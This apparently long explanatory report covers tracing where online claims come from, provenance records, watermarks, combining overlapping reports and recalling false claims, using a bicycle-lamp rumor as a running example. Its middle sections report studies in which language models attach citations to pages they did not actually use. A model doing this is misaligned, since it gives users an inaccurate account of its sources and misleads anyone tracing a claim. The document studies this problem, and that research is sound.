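Software can also use dates to rule out a link. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared English articles by the Slovenian Press Agency with reports the agency received from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. The program found 8,432 pairs of sentences from the same day with similar meanings. In 4,428 of the pairs (53%), the Slovenian article was older than the agency's copy of the foreign report. Discarding these and keeping only the earliest foreign match for each sentence left 1,087 pairs.

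Because so many pairs of similar sentences were discarded for being in the wrong order, many of the remaining pairs may be coincidences too, or both agencies may have used a third source. The researchers assumed that the earliest match was the most likely source, but the earliest report in a collection may not be the first one written.

The sentences that recurred most turned out to come from shared templates for covering similar events, not from copying. So honest reporters can write nearly the same sentence on the same day. Bara's proof that the content of reports can't always reveal whether they are independent applies here. A date helps only if it rules out one of the explanations.

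### Sources that coordinate without copying

None of these methods reliably detects when two outlets agree on a lie and then write about it separately. Metales and colleagues assigned such lies to pairs of real articles that had covered an event independently. Their software linked about 1% of these pairs, the same rate at which it wrongly linked honest reports, so the filter hardly changed the results for coordinated outlets. The rule that accepted any claim with two apparent origins accepted 99% of these lies but only half of the true claims, because the other half had only one source.

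A track record can help reveal copying if the same sources lie repeatedly. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of falsifiers who tried to outvote 25 other sources. If the falsifiers copied everything from each other, even 1,000 of them could not change a single answer. But six could change one if they filled half of their other entries with random answers, which made them look independent. Four could do it if the group's leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of their entries from it. Changing five answers took more than 700 of these careful falsifiers, because each additional shared lie made the group easier to detect.

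Two accounts that coordinate on a single rumor leave no such pattern. Exposing them requires evidence from outside the texts, such as proof of a common owner or a payment.

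## Recording where a claim came from

The Reddit user who repeated the battery rumor had just read it on the cycling forum and could have added a link in a few seconds. Anyone tracing the rumor ten days later has to infer its source from dates, shared wording and odd details, and the wording no longer helps once a machine has rewritten the text. An assistant can record its sources more easily than a person can, because its software already has the address of every page it fetches.

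A record can also show whether one of two identical posts copied the other, which their text alone leaves open. A poster can answer that question directly with a line such as "I timed my own lamp", though the reader still has to decide whether to believe it.

### A minimal record for one claim

A reader tracing a claim needs to know where it started and, for each report of it, the date, how the author knew, which earlier reports it came from (its parents), whether AI wrote or summarized it, and how the claim changed. Each claim in a post needs its own record. The table shows the record for the claim that Veldra changed the battery. To keep the table short, we assume the assistant read the forum post and not the repetitions on Reddit and X.

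| Field | Forum post (F1) | Assistant's answer (A1) | User's repost (F2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | F1 | F1 | F1 |
| Date | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
| How the author knew | Guessed, after one lamp died early | Read F1 | Read A1 |
| Parent reports | None | F1 | A1 |
| AI's part | None | Wrote the summary | Wrote the sentence; a person shortened it |
| What changed | Nothing | Dropped "maybe" and the two-hour running time | Dropped "according to users"; added "Confirmed" |

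The third row is the most useful. It shows that nobody after day 1 looked at a lamp, and that even the original claim was a guess. A reader of the repost can see from the last row that no evidence supports the word "Confirmed". If a second owner times another lamp and blames the new battery, the record for the running time has no parent, but the record for the battery lists F1 as its parent.

A record of where a claim came from survives only if every relay passes it on. If each relay does so 80% of the time, the record survives a chain of five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

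The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common format for such records, called PROV, in 2013. PROV describes a history as a graph of entities, activities and agents. Here, the entities are the two posts and the answer, the activities are writing, summarizing and reposting, and the agents are the people and the assistant. Labeled arrows show that the repost "was derived from" the answer, which "was derived from" the first post. PROV has narrower terms for quotations, revisions and primary sources, but recording that a "maybe" was lost would require a custom field. The format lets one program read another's records, but anyone can write a PROV file that names the wrong source.

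### What the available marks can prove

PROV records seldom accompany ordinary posts. Readers are more likely to come across a citation, a signed file, a watermark or a label.

| Mechanism | What it can establish | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Citation or link | That a page exists which a reader can compare with the claim | People copy the text without it; the page changes or disappears |
| PROV graph | Where the person who wrote the record says the text came from | It stays behind when someone copies, photographs or rewords the text |
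| Content Credentials | Who signed the file's history, and that nobody has altered the file since | Screenshots, re-saving, conversion to another format |
| Text watermark | That a particular company's model probably wrote or processed some of the text | Paraphrase, heavy editing, short excerpts |
| Platform label | That the author or the platform considers the post AI-made | Copying or rewording on another site; a cropped screenshot |

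Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Other software can check that the holder of the key signed exactly this file. The credential can also list the earlier files used to make this one, much like the parents in the table.

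By early 2026 the coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, but adoption was uneven. OpenAI has added the credentials to generated images since 2024, and the British government announced a trial in October 2026 in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. The standard also covers text, but a comment typed into a forum has no file to carry a signature. For the Veldra rumor, credentials would be most useful on a photograph of the battery's label. They could show which camera took the picture and when, but not whether the battery came out of a Veldra 3.

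Watermarking is the main way to mark prose with its origin. A language model writes one word at a time, and when several words would do equally well, a random number determines which one it uses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can test whether they match it more often than they would by chance. The pattern survives copying and pasting because it is in the words themselves.

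A watermark is detectable only if the model had enough free word choices. The assistant's answer on day 5 has only 12 words, and the facts dictate several of them, so a detector would probably find nothing in the repost. Even a positive result would indicate only that Claude was probably involved, not which page it read or which user it was answering.

The European Union's AI Act has made such marks more common by requiring companies to mark AI-generated output in a form that machines can detect. According to the law firm Bristows, the requirement starts on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, though on some older models they are unreliable with non-default settings. Google's SynthID also covers text, according to the United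 Nations University. In August, OpenAI's watermarking still focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

Few readers can check for a watermark. Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and another company's assistant can't detect the pattern without the key. CREATe, a copyright research center, reports that a developer has already released a tool said to remove the watermark.

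A filter that discarded all marked text would also lose new observations, for example if a German cyclist timed a Veldra 3 and had Claude translate the result for an English-language forum.

Visible labels have similar limits. The AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This requirement probably wouldn't apply to a post about a bicycle lamp. AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* proposes a tag that websites could use to mark a single paragraph or comment as AI-generated, but it is still a draft and relies on authors to declare their use of AI. TikTok announced more AI detection in July 2026 and took a seat on C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*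 (2026). However, someone who reads a claim as text on Reddit won't see the label TikTok put on a post making the same claim.

Even a perfect record of who made a claim doesn't show that the claim is true. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, states, "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth." For example, a signature on the BBC's article about the Casio F-91W would have proved that the BBC gave 1991 as the watch's release year, but the watch came out in 1989.

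### When the cited page is not the source

Citations are the only record of a claim's origin that assistants already show to ordinary users. But if a model answers from its training and then attaches a matching page, the citation points to a page the answer didn't come from. This can be worse than no citation, because an investigator will follow it and may count the page as the answer's source.

Checking that the page agrees with the answer doesn't show that the model got the answer from the page. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) chose 120 questions that the model Llama 3.1 8B could answer without any documents. When they supplied a passage that supported the model's answer, it gave that answer 119 times, which it could have done without reading the passage. When they edited the passages to support a different answer, the model gave the passage's answer 75 times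 and its original answer 37 times.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this kind of edit to measure false lineage. They gave six open models 800 questions with five retrieved passages each. When an answer contained a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages, they replaced that number in the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original, which was no longer anywhere in its input, it had answered from memory.

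Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified this way came from memory. Within one family of models, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for one about thirty times as large. Four of the six models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as when they had used the passages.

The rate also depended on how implausible the false date was. For one model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. Some of these answers therefore reflect sensible distrust of a bad page, but the model still cited a page it had not followed.

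Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic check, in which another model judges whether the passages support the answer. It was no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. A detector that compared the model's predictions with and without the passages did better, but even at its best, fewer than half of the answers it flagged had come from memory. It mostly measured whether the model could answer without the passages, and a model that can do so may still take its answer from them.

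In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tried to change which passage a model cited without changing the facts. They copied four consecutive words from the model's answer onto the end of a retrieved passage that it hadn't cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

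The citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of the claims tested on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web text. Three search agents trained from the same model did no better, and one did slightly worse on the fourth set. Their training had rewarded correct answers but never citing the right passage.

In this test, a model that cites the cartoon summary may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the summary does contain the claim once the four words are added. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. They also show how easily such tests can exaggerate the problem. In one variant, models cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but they had cited the same passages every time before the change. The earlier finding that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized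 came from a similar test of one model, without such a control, so it is a poor estimate for assistants in general.

Research on a model's internals suggests why a few words can matter so much. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal state between the two runs. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question contained the same name. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. In this model, at least, the process that produces a citation can run in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

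The best evidence on a product in everyday use comes from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, on 225 facts that had changed after its training. When the model searched, 53.6% of the time it opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. In August 2026 it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, citing the company's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. It had received 18 results and opened none.

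The cited page contradicted the answer in 2.6% of Luna's graded answers. Abbas and colleagues measured a broader failure that also includes citations that happen to agree with an answer from memory. When Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six open configurations the same fixed search results, 6.4% of answers based only on extracts were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Harder questions could explain part of that gap. But in a direct test on 50 sports claims, one model accepted the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when the page was already in its input.

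An assistant's software could record this difference without relying on the model's account. It would use its own log to enter "search extract only" or "opened the page" under "how the author knew". The log can show whether the model opened a page, but not whether it then used the page.

### Assistants that read their own notes

Some assistants store notes from past conversations and search them later. If an assistant notes that Veldra changed the battery, finds the note the following week and saves a new summary, its memory holds two records with one origin. Circular reporting can therefore happen within a single product, without anyone posting anything.

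Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested this with 190 questions in four memory systems. For each question, they stored an old claim that was the answer to a different question. In one condition, they left the claim alone. In another, the system retrieved it six times. In the third, the system also saved a new note derived from the claim each of the six times it retrieved it. They then added the same verified correction in every condition, ran 30 more searches without saving anything, and had the model DeepSeek V4 Flash answer the question.

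| What happened to the old claim | Its share of the search results before the correction | Final answers that repeated it | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored once | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Retrieved six times | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Retrieved six times, with a new note each time | 0.93 | 19.5–23.2% | 64.2–68.4% |

The share in the second column, which the researchers call Echo Density, gives more weight to higher-ranked results. Rank r has a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place counts 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. To calculate the density, the researchers take each result that is the old claim or one of its descendants, multiply its weight by its similarity to the original note, add up these products, and divide by the total weight of all places. In a list of five, an exact copy in first place alone gives a density of 0.34, and exact copies in the top three places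 give 0.72.

Repeatedly reading the claim did no harm, but saving new notes did lasting damage. The density fell to between 0.70 and 0.72 after the correction and then stayed near 0.66 for the remaining searches. The experiment forced the system to save a note after every retrieval, so its results don't measure how often this happens to real users.

The researchers' remedy relies on a provenance record. Every new note inherits a family label from its parent, even if its wording differs. The system includes at most one note per family in the material for an answer. If a verified correction exists, the system keeps the outdated family in storage but excludes it from the answer. Finally, it tells the model to prefer verified facts and checks the draft against them. Averaged over the conditions with repeated retrieval, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek and from 78.2% to 91.6% with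 Kimi K2.6.

Most of that gain depended on having the right answer available. DeepSeek's accuracy was 63.7% with only the family limit and the exclusion of outdated notes, and 91.2% once the system also supplied the verified fact. In a separate test where the correction was missing or unreliable, the full remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The main test also came with correct family labels, which identified copied notes but not which claim was right. Real systems would have to maintain those labels themselves.

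Other designs are meant to prevent the problem when the system saves a note. *ECHO* (2026) records events separately from interpretations of them, and *Eywa* checks each extracted fact against stored evidence and links the fact to that evidence. An assistant built this way would store "one owner reported a two-hour running time" as an event and the cheaper battery as somebody's interpretation of it.

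### Anonymous posters, forged records and missing records

The field that helps readers most can also do the most harm to the author. An employee who writes that Veldra changed the battery, and gives "I work in purchasing" as the source, may have identified themselves to the company. Masnick (2026) describes a similar scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker, who may not have used AI at all, wants to pass on footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it.

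Counting a claim's origins doesn't require names. A random identifier can show that two posts go back to the same person without revealing who that person is. But using the same identifier on several sites links accounts that the person may have kept separate for good reason. Authors therefore need to be able to leave the identifier field blank, although readers then have less reason to treat the post as a first-hand report.

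Forgery is harder to prevent. One person with four accounts can write "I timed my own lamp" four times, and a valid signature on each post would prove only that the holder of some key signed it. If assistants gave more weight to posts whose authors claimed to be independent, the marketers who already sell planted posts would make the same claim. An author who admits to copying is more believable, because the admission lowers the weight of their own post. The admission should count only if it comes from the author, because otherwise strangers could discredit real news by calling it a reprint.

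Most posts won't record where their claims came from for a long time. If software treats an empty parent field as "no parent", it will count the Reddit user who left out the link as a new source, and anyone can make a rumor look confirmed by deleting its history. Treating every unrecorded post as a copy would be just as wrong, since most owners who time their own lamps won't fill in a form. The field therefore needs a separate value for "unknown". With five posts marked unknown about the Veldra 3, the right probability could be anywhere from 17% to 98%. An assistant has no basis for choosing either end until links, shared details or replies from the posters narrow that range.

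## Combining reports whose origins overlap

An assistant that has found out where at least some of the posts came from still needs a rule for combining their reports. It can count every report in full, count each origin once, discount reports according to how much their origins overlap, or use a cautious rule that allows for any undetected overlap.

Counting every report is correct only if all are independent. Counting just one, as a filter does when it keeps one report per detected chain, is correct only if the rest are relays. Real threads often fall between these two cases, and sometimes nobody can tell how the posts are related.

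### A cautious rule from engineering

Engineers who combine data from many sensors often don't know how much of it overlaps. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes vehicles that exchange estimates of where other cars and pedestrians are. Each vehicle mixes its own measurements with the estimates it receives, and it soon becomes impossible to tell which sensor supplied what. The usual remedy is covariance intersection.

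Suppose two websites estimate how long the Veldra 3 runs, and their errors have variances v₁ and v₂. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. If the errors are independent, the precisions add up:

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂

If the second estimate is a copy of the first, v₁ and v₂ are equal and the combined precision is still 1/v₁, even if nobody noticed the copying. An assistant that used this rule could therefore read its own answer on a forum without becoming more confident in it.

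The method never understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate, whatever the correlation, as long as the original estimates didn't understate theirs. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that the method gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, a better bound may exist.

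The guarantee can make the combined estimate less precise than it needs to be. Forsling and colleagues show that when two estimates have variances of 1 and 4, the method keeps the better one and ignores the other. If the errors were independent, using both would have lowered the variance from 1 to 0.8. The loss is greater when both estimates have a variance of 1, because the variance stays at 1 when it could have been 0.5. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the results pessimistic because the method treats all its sources as fully correlated.

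Combining estimates helps more when they are accurate about different things. If one sensor locates a pedestrian accurately from east to west and another from north to south, the combined position is fairly accurate in both directions. Similarly, a post that copies a running time but adds the date of purchase is still useful for the date.

Engineers can also recover some of the loss if they know part of the overlap. Shao and colleagues mention a "split" version of the method, which separates errors known to be independent from errors that might be shared. Suppose each of two lamp timings has a variance of 1, half of it from the owner's stopwatch and half from weather that may have affected both. Averaging them halves the stopwatch part to 0.25 and may leave the weather part at 0.5. The total of 0.75 is safe and better than the 1 that the fully cautious rule would give.

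For yes-or-no claims, the closest equivalent is to average the reports' log-odds instead of adding them. Five lamp reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, would then count as one and put the probability of the battery rumor at 17%, the same as under a count-once rule. But the engineers' guarantee covers estimates of quantities, so for a rumor this is only an analogy.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, machines avoid the problem by exchanging what is new in their data rather than their updated conclusions. A post that says "Mine ran for two hours" is easier to combine with other posts than one that says "it's definitely the battery", because the conclusion may already be based on everyone else's reports.

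### What each rule costs

Comparing rules for combining reports requires cases in which the right answer is known. Shao and colleagues use hypothetical cases in which two sources each make three reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. For example, two cycling clubs might each buy a batch of lamps, and three members of each club might each test one lamp from their club's batch. The correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, depending on the case.

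Between the two extremes, the source forms an impression of the fact, and each report may distort it. For a correlation of 0.3, the source's impression is right 74.9% of the time, and each report reverses it 19.9% of the time. Three reports of "yes" can come about because the source had the impression "yes" and no report reversed it, or because it had the impression "no" and all three did:

- If the true answer is yes, the probability is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.387.
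- If the true answer is no, the probability is 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.135.

The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, about 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 65 to 35, or 1.86. Since 1.86 to the power of 1.70 is about 2.87, the three reports together provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones.

| Correlation | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source | Probability, starting from 50% |
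|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

The calculation is different when reports from the same source disagree. If two members of a club say yes and one says no, one yes cancels the no, and the remaining yes counts as exactly one report at any correlation below 1.

This matters for how a count-once rule picks its one vote, which could be the earliest report from each source or the majority of the three. The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between each rule's probability and the exact probability.

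| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| One vote per source, from its earliest report | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| One vote per source, from its majority | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

*Typical error in percentage points, calculated from the mean squared errors in the study.*

The majority rule is better than the earliest-report rule at every correlation below 1. At a correlation of 0.3, it is even better than counting every report. When a source's three reports split, the earliest is in the minority a third of the time, and keeping only that report discards the correction from the other two. The earliest-report rule also lets whoever posts first decide the source's vote, which helps anyone trying to plant a claim.

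### Why obeying a rule may not help

Many systems just tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 of their cases with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt contained everything needed for an exact answer, including the correlation and which reports shared a source. One version asked only for a probability. Another also told the model to "use only its earliest original report and count it once" for each source.

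| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | under 1 → 21 | about 1 or less → 15 | under 1 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 → 21 | 14 → 16 | 15 → 11 | 18 → 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 → 25 | 22 → 21 | 21 → 19 | 17 → 16 |

*Typical error in percentage points without the instruction → with it, calculated from the mean squared errors in the study.*

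Opus and Sol already gave almost exactly the right probabilities. They then followed the instruction in all 2,976 cases and replaced their correct answers with the rule's. When the errors were independent, the instruction made them discard two good reports out of every three.

Haiku followed the instruction nearly as often, in 94% of cases, but it had a real fault to correct. When the reports were pure copies, Haiku without the instruction counted three agreeing reports as 2.9 reports instead of 1, and the instruction cut its typical error from 18 points to 3. When the reports' errors were independent, it followed the instruction just as often and became much less accurate.

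Luna mostly repeated the prior probability it had been given instead of using the reports. When errors were independent, the rule's answer differed from the prior in 415 cases, and Luna gave the rule's answer in one of them. Its accuracy still improved, because the instruction moved some of its answers away from the prior in the right direction. At the other three levels, its improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

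A model that obeys the rule replaces its own error with the rule's, so it improves only if its own error was larger. A test of obedience doesn't measure whether it was. With independent errors, ranking the four models by obedience would put Opus and Sol first and Luna last, even though only Luna improved.

A milder note told the models that copies add nothing and told them to avoid both over-counting and under-counting. It did almost no harm, but it barely changed Haiku's answers about pure copies, where the strict instruction had helped most.

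Opus and Sol may still need help on the open web, where nobody supplies the correlation. In a follow-up, the prompt withheld some of the numbers and described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the fully informed answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. That comparison is a little unfair, since no one could have calculated the exact answer from the shortened prompt. The models also ran with different settings, with reasoning modes switched off for Haiku and Luna, so the table doesn't compare the best each model can do.

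### Training a model to ignore relays

Developers can also try to train a model to behave correctly. Huang and colleagues tried this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, using sets of invented reports about questions such as whether a valve is open. Within a set, some versions added only relays and others added a new measurement. The training penalized a model for changing its answer when only relays arrived, and for changing it by the wrong amount when a new measurement arrived.

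For comparison, the researchers trained the same models in the ordinary way, on the correct probabilities for individual examples. Adding eight relays in a row to a report shifted the ordinary models' log-odds by an average of 1.01 for Qwen and 1.11 for Phi, enough to turn 50% into about 73% and 75%. In the specially trained models, the shifts were 0.09 and 0.12, about 90% smaller, which would turn 50% into 52% or 53%.

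A model could achieve this by ignoring all new reports. To rule that out, the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and result, where one was a relay and the other a new measurement. The ordinary models' response to the difference was only 3% and 7% as strong as it should have been. After the special training, this rose to 78% and 77%, and the models still responded to a single new measurement about as accurately as before.

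The researchers ran the simulated loop described earlier, in which confident answers cause more reposting. They gave each model 128 runs of three rounds, followed by one new measurement. By the end of the third round, reports without new evidence had shifted the log-odds of the ordinary Qwen model by an average of 1.33 and those of the specially trained one by 0.38. For Phi, the figures were 1.10 and 0.10. The specially trained models also attracted fewer reposts because they stayed less confident. For Qwen, the number fell from 5.4 per run to about 4.5. The simulated users followed a fixed formula, so the loop can't show how real users would behave.

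The training was less effective when the test used prior probabilities and track records that hadn't appeared in training. The error in responding to new measurements fell by only 11% to 14%, and the probabilities themselves became slightly less accurate.

A greater limitation is that every prompt gave the correct lineage. A typical relay cited the earlier report and said that its own author had "run no new measurement" or something similar. With such complete records, a short program without a language model could calculate every correct answer, and the researchers wrote one to check their data. A trained model would be more useful for messy posts that a program can't parse, but the researchers didn't test such posts or false records.

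### Grouping reports before the model reads them

Software can do part of this work by grouping all reports from one origin into a single block before passing them to the model. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* proposes deleting only exact copies and keeping different passages together in the block, rather than keeping one report per origin.

The researchers tested how much the borders between blocks matter, using four open models and arguments about disputed questions. They showed the same 160 words of evidence from one source, in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting the evidence into four records raised the supported answer's probability by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

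Part of this effect came from the layout, because four records have more headings and labels than one. When both versions had the same six slots and differed only in how many contained text, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points, but it still went in the same direction for every model and both sets of questions.

In a further test with invented products, the direction of the effects varied between models. Splitting one advertising campaign into four differently written records made three models more favorable to the product, by 10 to 27 points, but made Mistral-7B less favorable by 4. Merging four independent reports reduced their influence on three models and increased it slightly for Qwen3-8B. Reversing the order of the records changed the effect for Qwen3-8B from 41 points in one direction to 50 in the other.

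Grouping therefore controls what a model reads but can't guarantee that the model will give each block one vote. If equal votes matter, a separate program should count them. The model would extract who observed what from the posts, and the program would combine the observations.

### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on what the assistant knows about the reports. For five posts about a lamp that dies after two hours, the options look like this:

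| What the assistant knows | Rule | Probability of a cheaper battery |
|---|---|---|
| Five owners timed their own lamps, and nothing else links the results | Count every report | 98% |
| One owner timed a lamp and four people repeated it | Count the origin once | 17% |
| Five owners timed their lamps in the same cold spring | Discount for overlap, trying correlations from 0.2 to 0.8 | 22% to 71% |
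| Nothing about where the posts came from | Calculate both extremes | 17% to 98% |

Most threads need more than one row. An assistant can work through them in this order:

1. Judge each claim in a post separately.
2. Give known relays no weight, however reputable the site that published them.
3. Ask what could have misled all the remaining observers at once, such as the weather, a faulty batch or the same blurry photograph. If there is a plausible answer, discount their reports with the effective-number formula.
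4. Treat posts of unknown origin first as relays and then as independent reports. If both calculations lead to the same answer, the missing lineage doesn't matter.
5. If they lead to different answers, look for the lineage of the posts that make the difference. If that fails, tell the user that the answer depends on whether those posts are independent.

What counts as the same answer depends on what the user wants to do. Someone choosing between two lamps might ignore a 17% chance that one has a worse battery. If the rumor were that the battery catches fire, a 17% chance would be reason enough to stop using the lamp before tracing the rumor any further.

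### Testing a rule on known questions

A developer can test whether a count-once instruction helps an assistant without knowing any correlations. Shao and colleagues recommend asking the assistant the same set of questions with known answers, both with and without the instruction, and having it state a probability each time. The developer then compares the Brier scores, which are the squared differences between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

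Suppose the assistant gives a claim 86% without the instruction and 65% with it. If the claim is true, the instruction raises the score from 0.14² ≈ 0.02 to 0.35² ≈ 0.12 and looks harmful, because lower scores are better. If the claim is false, the instruction lowers the score from 0.86² ≈ 0.74 to 0.65² ≈ 0.42 and looks helpful. Only the average score over many questions can show whether the instruction helps.

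"Many" questions means several hundred. With 170 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.03 if the two answers usually differ by about 20 points and the questions are close calls. That is as large as Haiku's improvement with pure copies, which was the largest among the four commercial models. Running the models is cheap by comparison, as the whole study collected 57,600 answers from those four models for $99.45.

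The questions should have the same mix of copies and independent reports as the assistant's real searches, since a set of only copied rumors would favor the instruction. Scoring the two kinds separately is also worthwhile, because an instruction that helps with copies but does harm elsewhere could still be useful if the software adds it only when it has detected copying.

A result applies only to the prompt and model that the developer tested. When Shao and colleagues reran some of their cases with a different sentence about answer format, Haiku's nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

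### When to report a single unverified origin

An assistant should say that a claim has a single unverified origin if every report it could trace leads back to one person or page and it found nobody else who checked the claim. For the Veldra rumor it might write, "The claim about a cheaper battery seems to come from one owner's guess, and I found no one who has examined the battery." A probability of 17% would be too precise, because the 5% prior and the ratio of 4 to 1 were assumptions.

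If the assistant traced only three of five posts, it should say so and add that the other two give no source.

A claim with a single origin needs no warning if that origin is in a position to know. For example, one notice on Google's own site is better evidence about a Google search update than twenty blogs, and "according to Google" is all the reader needs. Attribution would also be enough for a statement from Veldra about which battery it installs, although a company accused of secretly using a cheaper one has a reason to deny it.

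## Correcting a false claim after it has spread

Sometimes a claim's only source turns out to be wrong after other pages and AI answers have repeated it. Intelligence agencies handle this by issuing a "burn notice", an official statement to other agencies that a source is unreliable, often because the source invented information. Agencies that receive the notice are instructed to disregard everything that came from the source. The agency that circulated the source's reports should also recall them.

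### Why a recall depends on stored lineage

When the Pentagon's human intelligence service declared the Iraqi exile group's informant a fabricator, it did not withdraw his report, which supported Curveball's story. According to the presidential commission's *Case Study*, analysts kept using the report because nobody had electronically attached the fabrication notice to it. They had to remember that the notice existed and recognize the report as his, which its text did not always make obvious. One official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Colin Powell's speech to the UN, but he raised no objection because he didn't realize that some of the material came from this informant.

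In 2004 the CIA and the Pentagon's service went further with Curveball's own reports and withdrew all of them, which they could identify by his codename. But they had no system for tracking which finished papers and briefings relied on which reports, so nobody could list all the conclusions that needed correcting.

The recall was also late. Analysts who investigated Curveball's story in Iraq had concluded by October 2003 that it was false. Managers delayed the recall, partly because they hoped to question him first and partly, according to some analysts, because they worried about how a reversal would look.

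McLaughlin (2005), the CIA's former deputy director, argued that issuing a formal notice and withdrawing reports in the autumn of 2002 would have made the problem "unavoidably clear to all concerned". The exile's case suggests that the withdrawal matters more, because the October 2002 estimate used his report even though a notice about him had existed for five months. The Pentagon's service later began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the notice attached.

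### What a recall would take for an assistant

Suppose the cyclist who started the Veldra rumor opens the lamp and finds the original type of battery. A full recall would involve these steps:

| Step | What it means for the rumor | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the origin | The cyclist edits the forum post, or a moderator labels it | Yes |
| Find the relays | Someone identifies the posts and answers that came from it | Partly; rewritten copies are hard to find |
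| Refresh the search index | Search engines fetch the corrected pages again | Yes, but only for pages that somebody has corrected |
| Replace stored answers | Companies delete saved answers and notes that repeat the rumor | Yes, on their own systems; not where people have pasted the answers |
| Deal with training | Developers remove the claim from the data and from existing models | From the data, if they can find it; not reliably from a trained model |

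Editing the first post is better than deleting it. If the post is deleted, the copies on Reddit and X remain, but anyone tracing them back can no longer see the "maybe" that showed the rumor was a guess. The edited post should keep the original text and add the date of the correction and a photograph of the battery.

Correcting a false claim only at its origin leaves the relays that repeated it uncorrected. In the memory experiment by Li and colleagues, an old claim persisted through notes derived from it even after a verified correction. Someone has to trace the relays by hand unless each one carries a provenance record, which would let software list them all.

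If a company logs the pages behind each of its assistant's answers, it can search those logs for a withdrawn page and identify the affected answers, which the intelligence agencies could not do with their finished papers. It could then warn the users who received them. But this requires keeping records of what people asked, which reduces their privacy, and it wouldn't cover answers from another company's assistant.

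### What remains in training data and models

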